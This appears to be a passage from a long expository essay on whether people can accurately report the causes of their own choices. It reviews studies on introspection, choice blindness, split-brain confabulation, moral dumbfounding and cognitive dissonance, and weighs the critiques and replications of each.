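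A weight on a cord looks more like the solution than a bare cord does, so a sensible outsider would pick the decoy. Forgetting the hint would not explain why people preferred the decoy to it. The people who correctly named the swinging cord had no decoy to mislead them and may also have picked whatever looked most likely, which casts some doubt on their reports too.

People also report influences that seem to have had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported, but 86 per cent of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. In another study, a power saw outside the room had no detectable effect on how students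 rated a film, but 55 per cent of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. An out-of-focus picture also had no detectable effect, and here students did better, with only 27 per cent saying it had lowered a rating. As with the loan officer's refusals, effects in opposite directions could cancel out in these averages, but the students' reports about the crib passage could hardly be right unless it left many other people less moved.

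### Explanations from people who were not there

Nisbett and Wilson's second argument rests on a comparison between participants and outsiders, and doesn't depend on how often people are wrong. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had shown that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present, but their participants insisted that the other bystanders hadn't influenced them. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to people who had not taken part, those people also said that the presence of others would make no difference. If participants could see the causes of their own behaviour, we would expect them to identify those causes more accurately than people who had only heard a description.

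Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in an experiment. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether she had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then said how each of these five factors had influenced each judgement. Observers who had not seen a file answered questions such as how much someone's attractiveness would affect their liking for her.

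The table gives the correlations, where 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' predictions | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers accurately reported what influenced their judgements of intelligence, where it is common knowledge that academic credentials should count. The observers were accurate too, and their predictions correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. Neither group was accurate about the other judgements. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who know only a general description of the situation.

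When participants and observers are both right, their agreement is weaker evidence that they reached their answers in the same way. Two people may agree that it is raining because one has looked out of the window and the other has read the forecast. Shared mistakes, such as those in the bystander experiments, are harder to explain this way. Even so, Adair and Spinner (1981) argued in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* that using the similarity between observers and participants as evidence confounds the test. They also maintained that Nisbett and Wilson's data do not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that tell people what the experimenter expects of them. For example, a student who has just been asked about a noisy saw may well guess that the noise was supposed to matter.

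In a 1978 reply, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller criticised both the thesis and its statistics. They complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and had stated their position in a form that no evidence could refute. The second complaint is understandable, since a wrong report supports the thesis and a right one can always be attributed to a theory that happened to fit. But evidence that people regularly explain their choices better than well-informed observers can would count against the thesis.

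Smith and Miller also reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's data, because they thought the original tests inappropriate, and reported clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes. Each correlation in the table compares averages for only five factors. With so few points, the usual 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.14 runs from about −0.85 to 0.91, so the low correlations do not show that accuracy was nil.

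Averages can also hide what individuals know. If every reader exaggerated the effect of the spilled coffee by the same amount, those it affected most would still report the largest effect. Their reports would be wrong on average but would still contain information that no observer had. Smith and Miller recommended that researchers ask under what conditions people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they have it.

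### Choosing situations in which people would be wrong

Nisbett and Wilson said they picked the situations in their studies largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. Such cases can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong in ordinary life. In their defence, they said they had been very bad at picking, since most of the influences they expected to work had no effect and many that they expected to do nothing turned out to matter. This is quite good evidence that psychologists are no better than their participants at guessing what affects a choice, but it doesn't make the studies a fair sample of choices.

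Nisbett and Wilson (1977) were more cautious than their reputation suggests. They acknowledged that, to avoid looking silly, some shoppers may have denied that an item's position affected their choice, and that the studies could not show that people are never accurate. They expected people to report accurately when the real influences are noticeable and plausible and there are few plausible alternatives. They discussed evidence that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists can say, to some extent, how much weight they give to different facts, and attributed this to professional training, in which people learn how much weight each fact should have.

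*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, questions whether the stocking study is about introspection. It argues that sceptics wrongly expect introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a decision process, when its proper object is the process itself. It also argues that they confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it.

Nisbett and Wilson suggested that the position effect might come from a habit of shopping around, which leads shoppers to hold off choosing the garments they see first. A shopper might feel each pair in turn, from left to right, and switch to the new pair unless its knit seems worse than the last one's. She could remember every comparison and still not know that the order affected her choice, because to find that out she would have to see what she chose when the pairs were in a different order.

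If so, the shoppers may have reported their motivating reasons correctly. They would also have done so if being on the right had made a pair look better knitted. The study gives no evidence either way, because nobody recorded the shoppers' thoughts while they chose.

In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks faulted the methods behind many claims about unconscious influences on decisions, including how researchers measured awareness. Whether people seem aware of an influence can depend a good deal on what the experimenter asks and when.

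### What people can remember, and when

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, offered a theory of when to believe people's reports of their own thinking. People can report what they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory, which holds only a small amount of information. A little later, they have to retrieve it from long-term memory, where it may be incomplete or missing. If they never attended to something, they cannot remember it and can only infer what happened. Thinking aloud during a task should therefore give the best evidence, followed by answering a specific question immediately afterwards, and then by answering a general "why?" at the end of a session.

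By this standard, many of the questions Nisbett and Wilson discuss were poor. In one experiment, some participants took a dummy pill which they believed would cause palpitations and trembling, and then agreed to a series of electric shocks. They tolerated four times as much current as participants who could attribute these symptoms only to the shocks. An interviewer told each pill-taker that he had taken more shock than average and asked why he supposed that was. A typical answer was that he used to build radios and had perhaps got used to shocks. As Ericsson and Simon point out, it isn't clear that such a question is a request for a memory. Each participant was in only one group and had never compared himself with the other, so he couldn't recall why the groups differed.

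This objection is weaker against the interviewer's later questions. He asked whether participants had thought about the pill while taking the shocks, and they should have been able to remember whether they had. They typically said they had been too busy worrying about the shocks, and only 3 of 12 reported blaming the pill for their symptoms. If the pill worked as the researchers supposed, it mostly did so without any thought that participants could recall a few minutes later.

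Ericsson and Simon also read Maier's results differently. The people who failed to mention his hint were those who said the solution came to them in a single step. Everyone who described more than one step reported the hint. Ericsson and Simon suggest that when one thought leads immediately to the next, it may pass through short-term memory too briefly for the person to report it. This is a good explanation of why people left out the swinging cord, but it doesn't explain why they credited the decoy.

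Experiments in which people stated their reasons as they went along gave more encouraging evidence. Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell examined a card-sorting task in which participants stated the rule they were following on each trial. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, participants put the card where they had said they would. In another study, people's reasons for placing a card were consistent with where they put it on all but 2 of 1,962 trials.

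Such close agreement is imperfect evidence, since people may follow a rule partly because they have just announced it. Ericsson and Simon found little sign that merely voicing thoughts changes them, but having to explain them sometimes does. In one study they review, clinical psychologists took two or three times as long to make judgements when they had to explain them, and seemed to weigh the facts differently from before. Practice can also limit what people can report, because as a task becomes automatic, fewer of its intermediate steps reach short-term memory. A beginner may therefore be able to report how she decides when an expert can't.

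### Renting homes and choosing films

For many everyday choices, we weigh several features of each option against one another. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can report how they do this. They ran five studies with a total of 1,144 people in the United States. In the first three, participants made choices and described how they had made them. The first two studies used hypothetical homes to rent, and the third used real films. In the last two, observers tried to work out how somebody else had chosen.

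Each participant made 100 choices between two options, which the researchers described in a table of nine features, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. In the first study, everyone saw the same pairs of homes, and in the second, the researchers generated new pairs for each person. In the third, participants chose between films and had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen, so their choices had a small consequence. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it.

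To score the reports, the researchers needed an independent account of how each person had chosen. They assumed that she gives each feature a weight *w* between −1 and 1 and each option a value *x* on that feature between 0 and 1. In the fullest method, the overall value of an option is

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉.

People also take shortcuts. They may decide based on a single feature, weight all the features they care about equally, or consider only which option is better on each feature, not by how much. Some of these shortcuts can be combined, giving six possible methods, including the full calculation.

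The same tastes can lead to different choices, depending on how a person decides. Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else zero. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. If she multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, A gets 0.395 and B gets 0.405, so she narrowly prefers B. If she decides on size alone, she prefers A. If she considers only which home is better on each feature, not by how much, A gets 0.75 for size and B gets 0.20 for its kitchen, so she also prefers A.

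People are not perfectly consistent, so the model makes the better option more likely to be chosen, but not certain. The probability of choosing A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β*(*V*ᴬ − *V*ᴮ))), where *β* is larger for people who choose more consistently. Morris and colleagues fitted all six methods to each person's 100 choices to find the method and weights that best accounted for them. When they tested this procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they already knew, it identified the right shortcuts for over 80 per cent of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

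Participants then reported how much they had cared about each feature and in which direction. They also said whether they had used each of the three shortcuts, which the researchers described in ordinary language. For each participant, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine weights she reported and the nine that best fitted her choices, and checked whether her answers about the shortcuts were all correct. Observers in the fourth and fifth studies answered the same questions about somebody else.

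| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same for observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| Choosers who reported the whole method correctly (chance is 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The reported weights were also close to the fitted ones in size, with an average error of 0.12 or 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films on the scale from −1 to 1. The correlations alone could not show this, because someone who reported double each of her fitted weights would still have a correlation of 1. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single feature, which is easy to report. Without them, the average correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

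Most people got at least one shortcut wrong, and individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. People who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others.

Only 40 per cent of participants had used the full calculation. Morris and colleagues think this is one reason why earlier research on such choices found less self-knowledge. That research assumed that everyone weighed every factor, so a person who truthfully said she looked only at size could seem mistaken about how she had chosen.

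The correlation surprised specialists. The researchers described the home-rental task to 147 people in decision science, nearly all of whom had a doctorate or were working towards one, and asked them to predict the results. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted a higher figure. They also predicted, on average, that 36 per cent of people would report the whole method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

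### Did they look inside or work it out?

The comparison with observers directly tests Nisbett and Wilson's thesis. Each observer saw all 100 of one chooser's decisions and had to click on the option that the chooser had picked. This gave them far more information than the one-line descriptions that Nisbett and Bellows gave their observers. Morris and colleagues also paid the observers, but not the choosers, for accuracy. Even so, the choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights for homes as the observers' reports did, and five times as much for films. This meets the standard for awareness that Nisbett and Wilson set in 1977.

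A defender of the thesis could reply that the choosers drew on what they already knew about themselves. A woman who knows she hates small rooms can guess that size affected her choice without having observed herself choosing. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have this kind of private knowledge, and that they can also know what they were attending to or trying to do. They classed all of it as access to the mind's contents, not its processes.

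Morris and colleagues have some evidence against the reply. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age, race and so on. The second finding seems fairly weak evidence, because two women of the same age and background may feel differently about small rooms. The researchers accept that they haven't settled the matter, and propose an experiment that might. It would use subtle visual cues, which can change how much weight people give to a feature. If people who had seen such a cue could say how their choices had changed, knowledge of their usual tastes would not explain how they knew.

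Until someone runs that experiment, we won't know whether these reports would change if a person began choosing differently or only describe her usual preferences. For many purposes this hardly matters. A letting agent deciding which homes to show her needs only an accurate account of her preferences, wherever she got it.

### Labelled features and unnoticed influences

The shoppers and the renters were reporting on different things. Morris and colleagues asked the renters about features that were all listed by name. They also shuffled which home appeared on which side, and excluded anyone who picked the same side more than 80 per cent of the time. These precautions were sensible, but they removed the influence of position, which is the kind the shoppers had missed. The renters' success therefore doesn't show that the shoppers could have noticed the effect of position. It also means we have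 no reason to doubt a renter who says that size mattered most to her just because the shoppers failed.

Nisbett and Wilson mostly studied single judgements, testing influences that people would not think of as reasons, or that sound like reasons but had no detectable effect. Ericsson and Simon rely mainly on puzzles and rule-learning, where people work through steps they can describe. Morris and colleagues studied long runs of low-stakes choices, and their weights summarise how much each feature mattered across a whole run. So a renter may know that size usually matters most to her and still be wrong about why she turned down a particular home.

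We can't infer much from this about how well people can explain a decision they make once, such as whether to marry or take a job abroad, or how well they report influences they would be ashamed of. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less accurate about how they choose between other people, because they may not want to know about their biases or admit to them.

A loan officer reading a form is in some ways like the renters, because the form labels income, savings and address separately. Across a hundred files, she could probably say quite accurately how much weight she gives to savings. If she distrusts people from a certain part of town, we have much less reason to expect her to report the weight she gives to the address. If she refuses more people just before lunch, she, like the shoppers, would probably not believe anyone who suggested it.

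## Reasons produced for choices and verdicts already made

When a shopper said she had chosen a pair of stockings for its knit, nobody could show that she in particular was wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson knew only that position had influenced the shoppers as a group. To show that one person's stated reason didn't produce her choice, an experimenter has to know what did, or ask her about a choice she never made. Researchers have done both, and have shown that people can be led to invent reasons. It is harder to tell whether people usually do, because most of this work involves unusual patients or situations.

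### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Each half receives information from the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left half can produce speech. After the operation, a picture that appears briefly to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the half that can't speak. He can respond to it with his left hand but can't say what it was.

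Gazzaniga (1998), a neuroscientist who had studied such patients, described the best-known case in *Scientific American*. The left half of a patient's brain received a picture of a chicken claw, and the right half a picture of a snow scene. When asked to point to pictures that went with what he had seen, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The experimenters asked why, and he said that the claw went with the chicken, and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

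The experimenters knew he had picked the shovel because of the snow scene they had shown him. His explanation for the shovel was wrong, but he gave it together with his correct explanation for the chicken, when he could have said he didn't know why he had pointed to the shovel. Gazzaniga attributes such answers to "the interpreter", his name for a system in the left hemisphere that is always trying to explain what the person does.

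In an interview with Big Think, Gazzaniga applied the idea to everyone. He said the brain has perhaps thousands of systems that control what we do, and a "little narrator" that turns the results into a story, so each of us feels like a single, coherent person.

This is a large step from the evidence. An operation had cut the main route for information about the snow to reach the half of the patient's brain that controlled his speech, so he had no way of giving the real reason. But a loan officer who refuses an applicant because of his address may well have had a thought about the address that she could report if she wanted to.

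The patient, P.S., was also unusual among people who had undergone the operation. According to the biographical entry *Michael Gazzaniga*, he was the first whose right hemisphere could read, and he could use it to spell out answers to questions, though not to speak. Years of severe epilepsy may also have affected how such patients' brains are organised. A few such patients are enough to prove that someone can explain his own action fluently and falsely without noticing that anything is missing. To conclude that the rest of us often do the same, we would need evidence that the causes of ordinary actions are similarly cut off from speech.

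### Choosing one face and explaining another

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to get false explanations from people with no brain damage. An experimenter held up two photographs of women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid both face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and, on some rounds, explained the choice. On three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

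The researchers tested 120 people and left out two who saw how the trick worked, which gave 354 swaps. Participants showed signs of noticing only 46 of these at the time, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they identified in an interview afterwards brought the total to no more than 26 per cent. People were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked very different. They noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but still no more than 27 per cent at the time, even when the faces were dissimilar.

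Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*. Some explanations fitted only the wrong photograph. One participant who had picked a blonde woman was shown a dark-haired one and said he had chosen her for her dark hair, which cannot have been his reason for the original choice. Other explanations fitted only the photograph the person had really chosen. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said she had chosen it because the woman was smiling. The woman she had preferred was smiling, and she apparently didn't notice that the one in her hand was not. Other explanations, such as praise for a nice face, could have applied to either woman.

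How many swaps people seem to notice depends on how researchers ask. The interviewer began with general questions, such as what participants thought of the experiment and whether anything about it was odd. Later, the interviewer told them about the trick and let them sort through the photographs. If the interview had stopped after the question about oddities, the researchers would have counted only one swap noticed in retrospect. They also had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had been asked to look for them. Participants had no reason to expect the photographs to be swapped.

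### Comparing real reasons with invented ones

In the 2005 experiment, some people explained choices they had never made, because the photograph they chose had been swapped for another. Independent raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found them as emotional, detailed and confident as explanations of choices people had actually made. The one difference was that people explaining a swapped photograph questioned their own motives more often, though they did so in only 5 per cent of those explanations.

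Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, looked for subtler differences in a new set of explanations from 80 people. After discarding a few bad recordings and the explanations in which the participant had noticed the swap, they had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. They counted hedges such as "perhaps" and "I suppose", pauses, laughter, pronouns, nouns and adjectives, and measured how varied and dense the language was. They also used a program that compares texts based on which words usually appear together.

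Two differences appeared, both only when the experimenter had encouraged people to talk for up to a minute. Nouns made up 8.9 per cent of the words about real choices and 7.8 per cent of the words about swapped ones, and positive adjectives made up 4.7 and 3.7 per cent. The researchers found neither difference in the explanations from 2005. They had tested more than 30 measures, so we would expect one or two to look significant by chance. A standard correction for this would require a probability below about 0.05 ÷ 30, or 0.0017, and the probabilities for these two differences were 0.019 and 0.016. The methods could detect some differences, though, since the same kinds of word count showed more than twenty between men's and women's explanations.

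In a commentary printed with the 2006 paper, the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard wrote that people may use the same process to explain choices they made and choices they did not make. If so, the explanations of real choices may have been invented too. Johansson and colleagues replied that a shared process was now a hypothesis to test, and that they claimed only that people may sometimes confabulate about some kinds of decision.

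Their caution seems right, because two explanations can have the same wording and different origins. Counting the words in the loan officer's two identical answers about income would not have shown which one gave her real reason. Explanations of real and swapped choices hardly differ, so we can't tell from the wording how many explanations of real choices were true. A larger difference might have given researchers a way to spot invented reasons.

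### Does choice blindness matter outside the laboratory?

Moore and Haggard had two main doubts about the method. People may not care much which of two strangers is prettier, so when they are handed the wrong photograph, they may find it easier to make up a reason than to work out what went wrong. They may also suspect a swap but be too polite to mention it. Moore and Haggard suggested trying the method on moral decisions, where they expected people to be harder to fool.

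Johansson and colleagues used their interviews to answer the objection that participants had noticed the swaps but were too polite to say so. Many of the nearly 500 people they had tested by then were astonished to learn about the swaps. In 2005, they had described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to participants who had reported noticing nothing, and 84 per cent said they would have spotted it, which people who had secretly noticed the swaps would be unlikely to say.

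The same group tested whether the effect extended beyond photographs by setting up a tasting stall in a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the jars, and shoppers sampled what they thought was their choice again while explaining why they preferred it. They detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and fewer than half even when the researchers replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit. Few people care deeply about jam either, but in 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg reported a similar effect with people's answers to a survey on moral issues.

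Another objection is that participants may not have been explaining their choices at all. Someone holding a photograph who is asked "Why did you choose her?" may take this as a request to say what is attractive about the face. If she says that the woman has lovely eyes, the remark may be sincere and accurate. It would be a justification after the fact, but a rationalisation only if she meant that the eyes were why she chose the photograph. The longer explanations from 2006 give this reading some support. Praise in the present tense, such as "she has such a round little nose", appeared in 93 per cent of those about a swapped photograph and 84 per cent of those about a real choice. But 59 per cent of the explanations of swapped photographs also compared the two women in the past tense, which sounds much more like an account of how the person chose. The man who said he had picked the blonde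 for her dark hair was clearly giving such an account.

Moore and Haggard also mention a patient known as CU, whose brain damage made him use objects in front of him. During a test he peeled and ate an apple that he thought belonged to the examiner, although he had just had a meal. When the examiner asked him why, he said, "Because it is here". Moore and Haggard count this as a post-hoc rationalisation, but it seems to describe rather well what made him eat the apple. People who have to explain a puzzling action don't always make up a flattering reason. CU said he was hungry only when the examiner suggested it, and then only "a bit".

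### When an interviewer helps people remember

Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with photographs, but for some choices an expert interviewer guided participants through describing how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps, compared with the figure of about 20 per cent that Petitmengin and colleagues gave for the original method. They concluded that we are usually unaware of how we decide, but can become aware with the right kind of attention.

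The improvement suggests that choice blindness depends heavily on how closely people attend to a choice. If someone can avoid the mistake after a careful interview, the original experiment doesn't show a fixed limit on self-knowledge. However, a person can detect a swap by remembering which face she chose, even if she doesn't know why she chose it. An interviewer who gets her to dwell on a woman's hair and expression improves her memory of the woman, which would help her reject the wrong photograph even if all the reasons she gave were mistaken. To test those reasons, researchers would need to know what had influenced her choice, as Morris and colleagues did to some extent when they fitted weights to renters' choices.

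People can also make the opposite mistake. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action. People seem to identify what they chose from what they remember doing as well as from what they wanted.

### Moral verdicts without reasons

People readily produced reasons in the choice blindness experiments, but they run out of reasons in a case for which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt became known. A brother and sister, Julie and Mark, are travelling together in France and decide to have sex once, as an experiment. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. Haidt asked people whether it was all right for them to do this.

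Haidt, Fredrik Bjorklund and Scott Murphy put the story to students in 2000, and an interviewer challenged whatever reasons they gave. If a student mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer could point to the contraception, and if she said the siblings would be hurt, the interviewer could reply that the story ruled this out. The share of students who said the siblings had done nothing wrong rose from 20 per cent at first to 32 per cent by the end. The rest still disapproved, and many students eventually said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Haidt and his colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding*.

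Haidt used the case in his influential 2001 paper, "The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail", to argue that moral reasoning mostly comes after the verdict. On this account, a person who hears the story feels revulsion and immediately judges the act wrong. She then looks for reasons, and when the interviewer refutes them, she keeps her opinion because it never depended on them.

This is a version of Test A, which can wrongly classify someone with several good reasons as a rationaliser. A student may go on disapproving because she still has a reason that the interviewer hasn't answered.

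Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that most students did have such a reason, because they didn't believe that the siblings would be unharmed. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable they found various parts of the story:

| Part of the story | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The siblings will keep the secret | 83 |
| They will never do it again | 37 |
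| It will not damage their relationship | 25 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or those close to them | 20 |

Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 students much as Haidt's team had. Twenty-one disapproved of what the siblings did, and none changed their minds. After the interviewer told them that no harm had occurred or would occur, the average number of reasons they selected from a list fell from about 2 to 0.3. Fifteen of them endorsed the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By the usual signs, most of these students were dumbfounded.

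However, all 21 also said that they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. Many had dropped reasons that the interviewer had not rebutted. For example, some had said that the siblings could have been hurt, which is true even if they were lucky and no harm followed, just as we still criticise a drunk driver who gets home safely. Others had said that incest is wrong in itself. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of the students, and all of them agreed that they should not have given up their reasons. Most said that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

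In a third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students at intervals over a semester. They counted a student as lacking a reason to disapprove only if the student accepted that the siblings did no harm and thought breaking a moral rule for fun is acceptable when nobody gets hurt. Only 14 met both conditions, and 3 of them disapproved of what the siblings did. Their final estimate of the rate of dumbfounding was about zero.

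Haidt could reply that the disbelief is a rationalisation. A student who is revolted by the siblings and wants to keep condemning them has a motive for doubting that things turned out well for them. In the interviews, 19 of the 21 students who disapproved expected the relationship to suffer, compared with 1 of the 7 who did not disapprove. We would expect this result whether the students' disapproval caused their doubts or resulted from them. In their last study, Royzman and colleagues tried to make it less likely that disapproval was causing the doubts by leaving four weeks between asking for a verdict and asking what students believed, but the students' revulsion could have lasted that long.

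Still, their explanation has the advantage that the doubts are reasonable. A fair-minded reader who felt no disgust might well expect sex between siblings to damage a family. In an earlier study, Royzman and other colleagues also found that people who expected harm were more likely to condemn the siblings, but people who are easily disgusted were not. This counts against the claim that a flash of revulsion decides the verdict.

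### How common is dumbfounding?

The original study by Haidt, Bjorklund and Murphy never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and it didn't specify how to measure dumbfounding. The figure of 68 per cent, which Royzman and colleagues derive from it, includes everyone who still disapproved at the end, regardless of what reasons they still had.

*Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) measured dumbfounding in several ways. When people could choose an answer admitting that they had no reason, 20 per cent of a college sample and 16 per cent of an online sample chose it. Including people who wrote only that the act was "just wrong" or something similar raised the figures to 32 and 24 per cent. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study of dumbfounding outside the West, also treats both kinds of answer as signs of it.

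It is questionable whether "it's just wrong" should count as dumbfounding. Six of the students Royzman and colleagues interviewed began by saying something like this, but when the interviewer asked them to elaborate, all six explained that the siblings had broken a moral rule. A philosopher who thinks some acts are wrong in themselves might say the same without being dumbfounded.

The best evidence for Haidt's side may be a study in which he and Bjorklund had people keep something else in mind while discussing such cases. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* quote their report that this made people more dumbfounded without changing their verdicts or how easily they could be persuaded. If the verdicts depended on the search for reasons, we would expect interrupting the search to affect them. But distraction may only make it harder for people to put into words reasons they already have.

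Even if Haidt is right, dumbfounding is odd evidence that people rationalise, because someone who admits she has no reason is not inventing one. The rationalising would have to come earlier in the interview, when she mentioned inbreeding or hurt feelings, and Royzman and colleagues think she may have meant those reasons.

### Coming to like what you have done

People may also change their attitudes to fit what they have already done. Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance*, from the 1950s, holds that people feel uncomfortable when they notice a conflict between their beliefs, or between their beliefs and their actions. They can't undo an action, so they often reduce the discomfort by changing a belief.

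In the classic experiment, published by Festinger and James Carlsmith in 1959, students spent an hour on very boring tasks. The experimenter then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Later, the students paid $1 rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. According to the theory, $20 was enough to justify the lie, while students who had lied for $1 needed another justification and decided that the tasks hadn't been so dull.

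Psychologists call this method *induced compliance*. In later versions, participants typically write an essay arguing for something they oppose. The experimenter tells some of them that they may decline and simply instructs the others to write it. Only those who feel free to decline should need to change their attitudes, because the others can blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication of a 1983 experiment of this kind, with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. They found no significant difference in attitude between people who had a choice about writing the essay and people who had little choice. Both groups' attitudes differed from those of a third group, who had written about something neutral.

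The difference from the third group may have nothing to do with dissonance. Someone who spends several minutes thinking of arguments for an opinion may find one or two of them convincing. If she then gives those arguments as her reasons, she is reporting what changed her mind. A defender of the theory could say that the comparison wasn't a fair test, because students in a psychology experiment don't feel very free whatever the experimenter tells them. But earlier researchers relied on the same sort of instruction when they claimed to find the effect. The replication doesn't directly test what happens when people lie for a dollar.

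### Why choices can seem to change preferences

In *free-choice* experiments, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate all the items again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected item lower. For decades, psychologists took this as evidence that people exaggerate the merits of what they have chosen.

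Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the same result can appear when nobody's preferences change. A single rating is only a rough measure of how much a person likes something, and her choice provides further information about it. Suppose a large group of women all rate a toaster and a radio at 5 out of 8. (These figures are invented.) Their ratings are slightly inaccurate, and their real preferences are as follows:

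- A third of them like the toaster at 6 and the radio at 4. They choose the toaster.
- A third like the toaster at 4 and the radio at 6. They choose the radio.
- A third really do like both at 5, and pick one at random.

When the women rate the items again, their new errors cancel out on average. In the first two groups, the chosen item rises from 5 to 6 and the rejected item falls from 5 to 4, so the gap between them grows by 2 points. In the last group, the gap doesn't grow. The average growth across all the women is (2 + 2 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 1.3 points, even though no one's liking for any item has changed.

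To measure the illusion, Chen and Risen proposed having some people rate the items twice *before* choosing. Their choice can't have affected either rating, so if the second ratings still move towards the item they later choose, the movement must come from preferences they already had. Only a larger shift among people who choose after the first rating and before the second would show that choosing had an effect. When Chen and Risen tried this, the ratings moved even in people who hadn't yet chosen.

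In 2010, Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan avoided the problem in a different way. They asked people to choose between holiday destinations whose names, they were told, would flash up too quickly to see. No names appeared, so the choices couldn't reflect any existing preference. People's ratings still moved slightly towards the destinations they believed they had picked.

### How large is the effect?

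*Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated* (Stafford, 2020) is a reply to Cushman, who had described rationalisation as pervasive and exhaustively documented. Stafford calculated how far people's ratings had moved in some of the experiments behind this description, and he uses the size of that movement as one of his main pieces of evidence.

| Experiment | Average difference | Scale |
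|---|---|---|
| Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959 | 1.40 points between groups | 11 points |
| Brehm, 1956 | about 0.9 points | 8 points |
| Sharot and colleagues, 2010 | about 0.07 points | 6 points |

These amount to roughly 13, 11 and 1 per cent of the scale. The first two come from groups of 20 and about 30 people. Brehm's figure may also overstate the effect of choosing, because Chen and Risen's objection applies to it. Stafford blames the exaggeration partly on psychologists' use of statistical tests to show that an effect isn't zero, without asking whether it is large enough to matter. He adds that most of the experiments measured people's attitudes only once after the event, so they can't show that the errors persist.

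Stafford also objects to relying on split-brain patients and fictional characters with amnesia. He argues that they suggest what people are capable of, but not what ordinary people usually do. He also defends the shoppers who chose among identical stockings. If a psychologist asks you an impossible question, such as which of four identical pairs you prefer, he thinks it may be quite rational to give an implausible answer and stick to it.

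He accepts that it is reasonable to think people often rationalise outside the laboratory, where more is at stake, and that rating scales detect only a faint trace of it. But he argues that the experiments don't establish this.

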